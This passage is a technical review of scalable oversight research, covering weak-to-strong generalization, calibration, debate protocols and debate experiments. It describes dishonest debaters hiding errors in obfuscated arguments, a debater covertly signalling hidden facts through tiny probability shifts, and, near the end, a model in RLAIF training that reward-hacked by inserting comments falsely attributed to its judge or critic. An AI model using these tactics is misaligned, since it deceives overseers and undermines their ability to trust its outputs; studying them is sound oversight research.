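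Burns and colleagues say the weak labels are typically well calibrated but report no calibration results for the students. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured student calibration using small GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on harmlessness preferences. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. As the supervisor grew, the student's ECE first fell and then rose.

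They also state a theorem that limits how far the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's. For yes-or-no questions it becomes:

|ECE(student) − ECE(supervisor)| ≤ √(1 − exp(−d))

The term d measures the average disagreement between the two models' probabilities. The theorem can't hold in general. If it did, a developer could get a calibrated student by keeping it close to a calibrated supervisor. Suppose a supervisor assigns 50% to both answers on every question in a balanced set, which makes it perfectly calibrated, and a student always assigns 51% to the right answer. Their probabilities hardly differ, so the theorem allows a gap in ECE of only about 0.014. But the student is always right at 51% confidence, so its ECE is 0.49. The theorem's upper limit holds if the student's small departures from its supervisor carry no information about which answers are right, but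 weak-to-strong training works only when they do.

A weaker model can improve a stronger model's calibration if the weaker one is better calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects an overconfident chat model using the base model it was trained from. In the paper's example, one model forecasts a 10% chance of success for half of a set of investments and 70% for the rest, which implies that 40% of them will succeed. A calibrated reference model forecasts 50% for each. The two models can't both be right, and the smallest change that makes them consistent raises the first model's forecasts to 20% and 80%. If half of the investments succeed, this improves the average Brier score by 0.01, no matter which ones they are.

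On three multiple-choice tests with models of about 8 billion parameters, the method cut the chat models' ECE by over 40% without using any correct answers. It assumes that the reference model is at least roughly calibrated on the questions being asked, which nobody can confirm for readings of Linear A. It also makes no correction when the two models' forecasts are consistent with each other, so if both give Nouadhibou 90%, the answer stays at 90%.

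### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student can outperform its supervisor only by failing to copy some of its errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorise them. Students were much more accurate than their labels when the researchers replaced a supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, but they improved very little on supervisors built to make errors that students could easily reproduce.

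Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into an inequality. Let E(a, b) be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then:

E(student, truth) ≤ E(teacher, truth) − E(student, teacher)

The last term, the misfit, measures how badly the student fits the labels it trained on. The student's error is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least that amount.

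Suppose a teacher's scores for a set of answers are wrong for two unrelated reasons. The teacher penalizes hedges, which adds 4 to its average squared error, and it reacts to layout quirks that the student's features can't express, which adds 1. The student learns the penalty on hedges but not the reaction to layout, so its error is 4, the teacher's is 5, and the misfit between them is 1.

The proof is geometric and represents each possible set of predictions as a point. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the one nearest the teacher. If the truth is reachable, and every weighted average of two reachable points is too, then the lines from the trained student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

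These conditions are hard to meet. Blends are always reachable when a developer trains only a model's last layer, but usually not when the developer trains the whole model. The student must also be able to match the truth but not the teacher's predictions. A student flexible enough to match the teacher exactly has no misfit, so its guaranteed gain under the inequality is zero.

Misfit is an attractive measure because a developer can compute it without any true labels, but it can be hard to interpret. A large misfit may mean that the student has misunderstood the task, and a small one isn't reassuring either. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) points out that a strong reward model may agree closely with a weak one because they share the same errors.

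*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extended the inequality to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, then removed the conditions about blends and about the truth being within reach. The price is an extra term:

Student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

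The inequality now describes averages over many possible training runs. Suppose we trained the teacher repeatedly on different samples of data, then averaged the predictions of all the teachers that could have produced this particular student. The term ε shrinks to zero as the student's predictions approach that average. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one teacher to the next, but it doesn't remove an error that every teacher makes.

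Xu and colleagues also find that, with cross-entropy, a student gains more when its predictions are closer to 0 or 1. They recommend adding a second loss that is less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty, which consistently improved students' performance in their tests. Like the confidence loss, these changes favour firm predictions, so an increase in accuracy is weak evidence of whether the student's confidence is justified.

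The number of labels also matters. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and a student that are equally capable linear models, each trained to fit its data exactly. The student can still beat the teacher, but only when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it doesn't learn the task, and with too many it learns the teacher's errors too. When the student has more features than the teacher, extra labels hurt if labels are scarcer than features and help if features are scarcer.

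This is theory about simple models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern during training in a small image-style network. With plenty of data, the student first corrected nearly all of its teacher's mistakes, then lost that benefit as it went on to fit every label. A developer who buys more ratings from the same raters, or trains on them for longer, may therefore get a model that reproduces their errors more closely.

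### The most accurate supervisor is not always the best

If a student passes over some errors and copies others, a supervisor's accuracy is an incomplete guide to its value. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students and squared error. They split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a part that it can't, which it filters out. Here is an example with two supervisors and a student that would make no errors if it had perfect labels:

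| | Error the student can represent | Error it can't | Supervisor's total error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Supervisor B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Supervisor A is much more accurate, but B trains the better student. Weighting several supervisors by their accuracy can go wrong because it gives B very little weight.

Unlabelled data can't always show whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations that have identical questions, supervisor labels and resulting students, but different true answers. The student's error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Choosing between supervisors therefore takes some true labels, but the number can be small because it depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student. A developer could use this method to choose between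 three panels of raters for medical questions, but not for questions that nobody can check, because those have no true labels available.

### Learning when to trust a label

A developer can also keep a single supervisor and throw out its worst labels. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5–20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate.

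Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead record the activations in the supervisor's last layer as it finishes writing an answer. A small network, called a trust function, uses these to estimate the chance that the answer is right. They train the trust function on questions with known answers, then apply it to the supervisor's answers to other questions of the same type. They train the student only on the answers that score highest.

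The table gives accuracies for four combinations. "Unfiltered" means the same number of weak labels, chosen without regard to trust.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered | Most trusted | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
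| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the results as near-lossless, which fits the first two rows. Their recovery figures aren't comparable with PGR, because the figures are measured from the student's accuracy before training, while PGR is measured from the supervisor's accuracy. On the knowledge questions, the student would have had a PGR of 78% before it saw any weak labels. Much of the benefit on these questions also came from practising the task, since unfiltered labels from a supervisor that was wrong almost half the time raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

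In chess, students trained on filtered labels could outperform those trained on true labels. The trust function favoured easier puzzles, but this explained part of the gain only for smaller students. The trust function also kept some very good moves that the dataset's answer key had wrongly rejected, and 66% of these moves led to a forced checkmate.

The trust scores were well calibrated on the knowledge questions (ECE 0.03) and the chess puzzles (0.02), but less so on the two maths sets (0.11 and 0.14). So a small network can use a weak model's activations to estimate how often that model is right, on questions whose answers the network was never given.

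But it has to learn this from a labelled set of the same kind, which was the MMLU exam collection for general knowledge and a set of easier problems for competition maths. The trust function worked on new sets in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Human raters have no activations to read, so a developer would probably have to train a reward model on their verdicts first and apply the method to that model.

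### Would a student inherit a bias against hedging?

In both theory and experiments, students learn a supervisor's errors when those errors are simple and consistent, but not when they are random or too complicated for the student to represent. A bias against hedging is very simple, because a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" is easy to detect, and it is consistent, because a rater who dislikes the phrase will dislike it on every subject. We should therefore expect a student to inherit this bias more fully than it inherits a rater's scattered mistakes about capitals. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested directly.

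The closest evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who built artificial supervisors that were all equally accurate but wrong in different ways. One gave the wrong label on the longest prompts. Students learned errors of this kind much faster than the errors of a real small model. In a more extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's. The student could then copy the answer from the prompt, and average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

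Fein and colleagues found that existing reward models penalize hedges. This may also be a sign that reward models learn errors from their labels, but they could have learned the penalty from entirely correct labels, because hedged answers are wrong more often.

A direct test would need pairs of right and wrong answers, with hedges added to each at random. One supervisor would choose wrongly only when the right answer had a hedge, and another would make the same number of mistakes at random. The experimenter would train identical students on the two sets of labels, then count how often each student rejected a right answer because of its hedge. The experimenter would also measure the students' calibration, which Burns and colleagues did not do.

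Even if the inference is correct, some of the remedies might help. A trust function trained on checkable questions could learn that a rater's verdicts are unreliable when the right answer has a hedge, and this might carry over to uncheckable questions in the same format. But filtering out those verdicts would leave the student with few examples that compare a hedged answer with a plain one. How the student treated hedges would then depend mostly on its earlier training.

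The confidence loss is less promising because it reinforces the student's existing predictions. This helps if the student rates answers by whether they are correct, but hurts if it rates them by how sure they sound.

### Human supervisors are not small models

Burns and colleagues give one reason their experiment may be too optimistic: their students had read a great deal of human writing but had no particular practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. A capable model is very good at predicting what people will say, so it may find human errors much easier to imitate. *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls a model that answers as a human would a "human simulator", and this problem may be worse with human raters than with GPT-2-sized supervisors.

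The other concern is that the students had probably seen their tasks during pre-training. The web contains many simple science questions with correct answers, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge the students already had. Pre-training can't supply the correct reading of an undeciphered tablet in the same way, because no text contains it. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern because its student had never seen image labels, but people could already label those images.

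The small supervisors also had advantages that raters lack. They had trained on true labels for the same task, whereas nobody has graded raters' judgments on questions that can't be checked. On the language tasks, they gave calibrated probabilities, while most raters give only a choice. The experiment also ended once the student had learned to judge answers. It didn't include the last stage of RLHF, which could amplify any bias the student had inherited.

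In other respects people make better supervisors. The small models labelled each example in a single pass, while a person can look something up, ask a colleague or say that a question is beyond them. People can also ask the stronger model to explain its answer and have another model look for mistakes in it, so their labels can go beyond what they could have worked out alone.

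## What does debate guarantee when the judge cannot check the answer?

Debate gives each model a reason to look for the other's mistakes, because finding them helps it win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model against each other in a zero-sum game. Both copies answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answers. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

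### Narrowing a claim to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game by counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all but can test a single number. Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range. She claims 95 primes up to 500, which is right, and 74 above 500, where there are 73. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half. Alice then claims 37 primes between 501 and 750, which is right, and 37 between 751 and 1,000, where there are 36. Bob points to the upper half again. After at most ten rounds only one number is left, and Alice has to maintain, for example, that 899 is prime. The judge finds that 899 is 29 × 31, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 168, Bob would have had no false half to choose.

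The judge checked a few additions and one number instead of a thousand. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 100 rounds.

Informal arguments can follow the same pattern. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice may object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob may reply that an expedited one takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument instead of listing every advantage of both places, assuming that each side has chosen its strongest points.

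### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues prove that debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge is only a fast algorithm. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A judge who only checks a finished solution can handle only NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) later showed that the number of steps the judge examines need only grow logarithmically with the question's size.

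Optimal play is a strong assumption. In the prime-counting example, Bob must always know which half contains the false count, and for very large ranges no practical computer could work that out. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The judge must also be right about the last step. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct, so the false-approval rate f is zero by definition. In practice it isn't zero, and Alice can choose where to put the lie. For example, she would claim that 899 is prime rather than that 900 is, because the judge is less likely to notice the error. The relevant rate is therefore how often the judge accepts the most convincing false step, which may be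 much higher than the rate for an average one. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, selecting better ones and taking majority votes, but a majority vote doesn't remove a mistake that most judges share.

### Errors that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a problem with the other assumption. When people played the game, the dishonest side could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

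One illustration uses RSA-2048, a public 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A debater defending the false claim that it has no prime factors can pick a dividing point and say that there are none below it and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't say which without factoring the number.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two steps is false: the implication if A is true, and A itself if it isn't. The dishonest debater can defend each step in the same way, so ten rounds produce 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. If the honest debater has no idea which one it is, the right confidence is 99.9%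 in each step and 0% in the conclusion.

Those figures are perfectly calibrated, but Bob still loses the debate because the rules require him to attack a particular step, and whichever one he picks is almost certainly true. He can protest that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. A judge checking steps at random would have to check 512 of them for an even chance of finding the error.

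*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol that lets an honest debater win with limited computation, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because the version a human can check may be far too long to write, even when the model's own computation is short. Breaking the argument into parts avoids writing it all out, but allows errors to be hidden in it again.

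### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice is the prover, who breaks up the claim, and Bob is the estimator, who assigns probabilities to the parts. The protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
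2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into parts.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the parts, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each part true or false, and a fixed rule combines them into an outcome for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the current claim, and the steps from 2 onwards repeat. In the last round, a human verdict supplies the outcome.

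In each round, Alice's payoff is:

weight × s × (outcome − Bob's earlier probability)

Here s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the weight increases each round.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with eight parts that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. Bob gives the claim 0% and says that exactly one part is false, with each equally likely to be the one. Every part then has a probability of 87.5%. These figures agree with each other, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a part and says that Bob's figure is too low, her average payoff, before weighting, is:

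7/8 × 0.125 − 1/8 × 0.875 = 0

Alice can gain only if she knows something about where the error is that Bob's figures don't reflect. If Bob had treated the parts as independent, 87.5% for each would have implied 34% for the whole claim, and Alice could have gained from the mismatch with his original 0%.

Bob can now use a set of probabilities to claim that there is an error he can't locate. He doesn't have to know which parts are true, but his probabilities must be ones that Alice can't tell apart, on average, from the real answers. This is a demanding form of calibration because it has to hold against an opponent who searches for exceptions.

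### The price of stability

A dishonest Bob can abuse the same freedom. If all eight parts are true and Bob gives the same figures as before, his estimate for the whole claim is wrong by 100 percentage points, but his estimate for each part is wrong by only 12.5. Alice can still catch him on a part, but she gains only an eighth as much.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. When eight parts must all be true, ρ is 8. When a claim depends on a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be overturned to lose the majority. The weights in the protocol grow by a factor of ρ each round because Bob can spread his error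 across many parts.

Under the main theorem, an honest Alice who can answer every part and has a stable breakdown earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, where d is the number of levels. The theorem also guarantees that for any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error, so she does best by answering correctly. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few parts.

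The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, so if stability fails, the protocol may reject a true claim but still doesn't reward false ones. For mathematical proofs, where one bad step can invalidate the whole argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest computer-checked proofs instead.

The original theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the definition was corrected in July 2026. The corrected guarantee still has significant gaps. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists without giving a way to find him. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, but whether this would get close enough is an open question.

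### A stronger guarantee without probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks the claim into parts and says which are true. Bob then checks whether small errors in the parts could overturn the conclusion too easily. If they could, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random and the debate continues on it, until a human checks the last part.

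In the paper's example, a claim is true if more than half of the papers in a field are correct and support it. If the claim is false but Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support. Bob can pick one of those at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misdescribed paper, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, Bob wins by objecting that a single mistake would overturn her conclusion.

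For other rules of combination, Bob solves a small optimisation problem to find how often to pick each part. The quantity it computes, fractional block sensitivity, equals ρ. If Alice's answer is wrong, each debate catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4, three levels and 99 parts at each step, a full check would cover 970,299 final claims. Each debate would catch a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability.

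This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that the protocol is close to the best possible. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that learns about human judgments only by asking for them needs on the order of ρ^d judgments to settle the question. The 1,024-step argument has a sensitivity of 2 at each of ten splits, so the bound is on the order of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, judgments, and no such method can do much better than checking most of the steps.

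The theorem requires a judge who never makes a mistake, and this requirement matters more when the debate is repeated. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a true final claim 1% of the time. An honest Alice would then have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates, so the developer would have to compare loss rates instead of rejecting her after one loss. Each further check increases the chance of rejecting a false claim, but also the chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. Zhang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a person questioning a single model.

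### Does "I don't know" ever win?

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can defend that admission. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and to rebut her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska could offset. They also saw a risk in rewarding ignorance too much, since debate is useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know. A developer would notice that problem, but would find it harder to notice when Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob failed to show that she should have.

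Whether a debater benefits from saying "I don't know" depends on how the judge's verdict is turned into a reward. The following comparison does not come from a published paper. Suppose both debaters have the same evidence, and the best answer given that evidence has probability p of being right. The judge learns the truth, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. "I don't know" beats a wrong answer and loses to a right one. If both debaters say the same thing, each gets 1/2.

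Let p be the probability that the best answer is correct. If the opponent gives that answer, saying "I don't know" earns 1 − p on average, and repeating the answer earns ½. If the opponent says "I don't know", answering earns p on average, and also declining earns ½. In both cases, answering is better when p is above 50% and declining is better when it is below. A win-or-lose debate can therefore reward admitting ignorance, with the same threshold as an exam that deducts one point per error. But a debater makes the same firm statement whether it is 51% or 99% sure.

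If the judge can't find out the truth, the chance of approval replaces p. The lenient rater from before approves 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so declining is the better choice only when p is below 20%. If the opponent's criticism lowers the false-approval rate, f, to 10%, the threshold returns to 50%. On questions where the opponent has no criticism that the judge can follow, f stays high and so does the incentive to guess.

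A developer could instead set each debater's reward equal to the final probability that the judge assigns to their answer. Debaters would receive the same reward on average if the judge picked a winner at random with those probabilities, so this scheme is no more sensitive to uncertainty. Debaters who are 70% sure still gain by persuading the judge to be 90% sure. On a yes-or-no question, answering "I don't know" leaves an undecided judge at 50% and earns about half a point. Any debater who can persuade the judge will do better by arguing.

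The incentives change when the debaters state probabilities and are graded with a proper scoring rule. Barnes and Christiano recommend this because win-or-lose scoring rewards overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. The table compares both payoffs for our earlier example, in which the evidence favours Nouakchott over Nouadhibou by 70 to 30. The opponent claims to be certain of Nouakchott, and the judge learns the truth. In the win-or-lose column, whoever gave the true answer the higher probability wins. The last column shows the opponent's expected Brier score minus the debater's, so higher is better for the debater.

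| Debater's statement | Chance of winning | Advantage in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of Nouakchott | 50% (tie) | 0 |
| 70% Nouakchott | 30% | 0.09 |
| "I don't know" (50% each) | 30% | 0.05 |

The scoring rule pays for admitting ignorance when the opponent overclaims, and pays more for an accurate 70%.

As with raters, scoring a debater's stated confidence against the judge's verdict rewards the debater for predicting the verdict. Scoring it against the judge's final probability can reward the debater for reporting the judge's uncertainty instead of its own. For example, if a debater is 90% sure of a reading of a Linear A tablet but nothing in the debate can move the judge from 50%, the debater scores best by reporting 50%.

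Prover-estimator debate does better because Alice tests Bob's doubts. If he gives 50% to a part that Alice knows is true, she can gain by picking it and saying that his figure is too low. If she doesn't know either, she can't gain on average. This is close to the balance that Irving and colleagues wanted, but it applies only to Bob, because Alice still has to answer yes or no. A developer who wanted to show users a confidence figure would probably have to take it from Bob's opening estimate.

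The protocol of Li and colleagues includes no way to state uncertainty. Bob can be completely ignorant about the parts without harm, because picking them at random is enough. Alice must call every part true or false, even if she is guessing.

### Judgement calls and shared mistakes

Breaking a question into parts doesn't always produce steps that a judge can reliably check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss using AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI is safe. One part of that question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new one. Experts could disagree about this, and breaking the question down further might not settle it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that debate still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody knows how often this is true.

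The definition of stability gives a rough idea of how accurate the judge must be. If each final verdict is wrong with probability at most ε, applying the definition at each of the d levels shows that the top answer is wrong with probability at most ρ^d × ε. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a 1% error rate in the verdicts allows an error rate of up to 64% at the top, and a 0.1% error rate allows up to 6.4%. These are worst cases, but they show that a fairly accurate judge may not be accurate enough for a deep debate.

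Bowkis and colleagues also object that existing protocols can't combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated. Suppose ten papers support a conclusion, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion fails only if all ten are wrong. The chance that it fails is one in ten billion if the papers' errors are independent, but 10% if every error would come from the same doubtful assumption.

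Stability partly answers this objection because it doesn't assume independence. In this example ρ is 1, so the bound on the error is 10%, which is exactly right when all the papers fail together. Prover-estimator debate also lets Bob state how the parts depend on each other, but the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is about a billion for ten papers. Neither helps when nearly all judges share a misconception about the final step, because ε is then close to 1 and the mistaken verdict counts as the truth in the theorems.

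### True statements chosen for effect

A debater can also argue honestly for the right verdict and still steer the judge's beliefs about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about the cause, so the opponent gains nothing by disputing it.

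Holland and colleagues prove a related result for a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability at every step of a long computation. She can signal a hidden fact by shifting each report slightly up or down. If the shifts are small enough, an honest opponent has no grounds to object and Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. The information in the transcript still grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps.

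The theorem measures how much the transcript reveals, not whether it misleads anyone. With the paper's constants, the shifts must also be smaller than about 0.0004, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. Shifts that small wouldn't noticeably affect calibration. The bridge example is more concerning because a person deciding what to believe about maintenance responds to which evidence is selected rather than to such small shifts.

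Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average deviation over a window of recent steps, which exposes a persistent shift too small to see in any one report. This requires more work from the judge, and shifts that alternated in a prearranged pattern would presumably cancel out in the average. Barnes and Christiano address misleading arguments about the question itself more directly. They add a question to each round about which answer the statements so far support, so the honest debater can attack a false implication even if every statement behind it is true. This works for the question of whether the bridge is unsafe, but the question of who neglected it would need a separate debate.

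## What have experiments with debate shown?

The theorems assume debaters who play perfectly and judges who get the last step right, whereas experiments use real ones. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The results from 2022 to 2024 depended largely on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates about a text hidden from the judge did not help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled human debaters and longer exchanges. Judges who couldn't read the story were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4 was the debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found gains with model debaters, again with the text hidden. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play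 Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters to win raised judges' accuracy by 4 points, while training consultants brought no such gain. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tried a wider range of tasks and found smaller or mixed gains when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

When debaters can read a story that the judge cannot, the honest debater can win more easily by quoting the line that settles the question. Nobody can quote such a line about the meaning of a Linear A tablet, because the script is undeciphered. Experiments in which the judge sees everything the debaters see are therefore a better guide to questions whose answers cannot be checked.

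### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid no information from the judge. A model wrote a solution to a programming problem or to a grid puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. The same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the model defended its solution without a critic. Neither version required the model to argue for an answer it thought was wrong.

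They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. A judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are right.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
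| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings that gained, the false-approval rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and the false-rejection rate hardly changed. Reducing false approvals is more useful than reducing false rejections, because guessing earns more reward than "I don't know" when the false-approval rate is high.

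In the pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself 67–82% of the time. With a critic, it did so only 16–31% of the time, and otherwise mostly summarised what each side had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because each pairing met both conditions or neither, the experiment can't show which one matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a later version of the work that adds mathematics, describes the dividing line as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

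Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who also read the later rebuttals reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. On programming problems, adding a second consultant did not match the gain from adding a critic, so the gain didn't come from extra computation.

In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judges had more or less adopted the critic's opinion. That works well if the critic is honest, but then a developer could use the critic's opinion directly. The judge becomes important when the critic has a reason to mislead, but these critics were not rewarded for winning.

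### Training against a judge that never learns

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gave the critic that reason. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict takes the place of a human rater's. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems as follows:

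1. Alice, played by the model, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, played by the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times and never receives any training itself.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

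The baseline leaves out Bob. In a third version, the researchers rewarded Alice for matching an answer key, which they otherwise used only for measurement.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its yes-or-no verdicts and the truth. In terms of the false-approval rate f and the false-rejection rate m, it is:

MCC = (1 − f − m) × √[p(1 − p) ÷ (a(1 − a))]

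Here p is the share of answers that are right and a is the share the judge approves. Suppose 70% of answers are right, f is 0.4 and m is 0.1. The judge then approves 75% of answers, and the MCC is about 0.53. If Alice gets no better at maths but learns to write so persuasively that f rises to 0.7, her reward goes up because the judge approves 84% of answers, while the MCC falls to about 0.25.

The baseline followed this pattern. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while her reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell. She had learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

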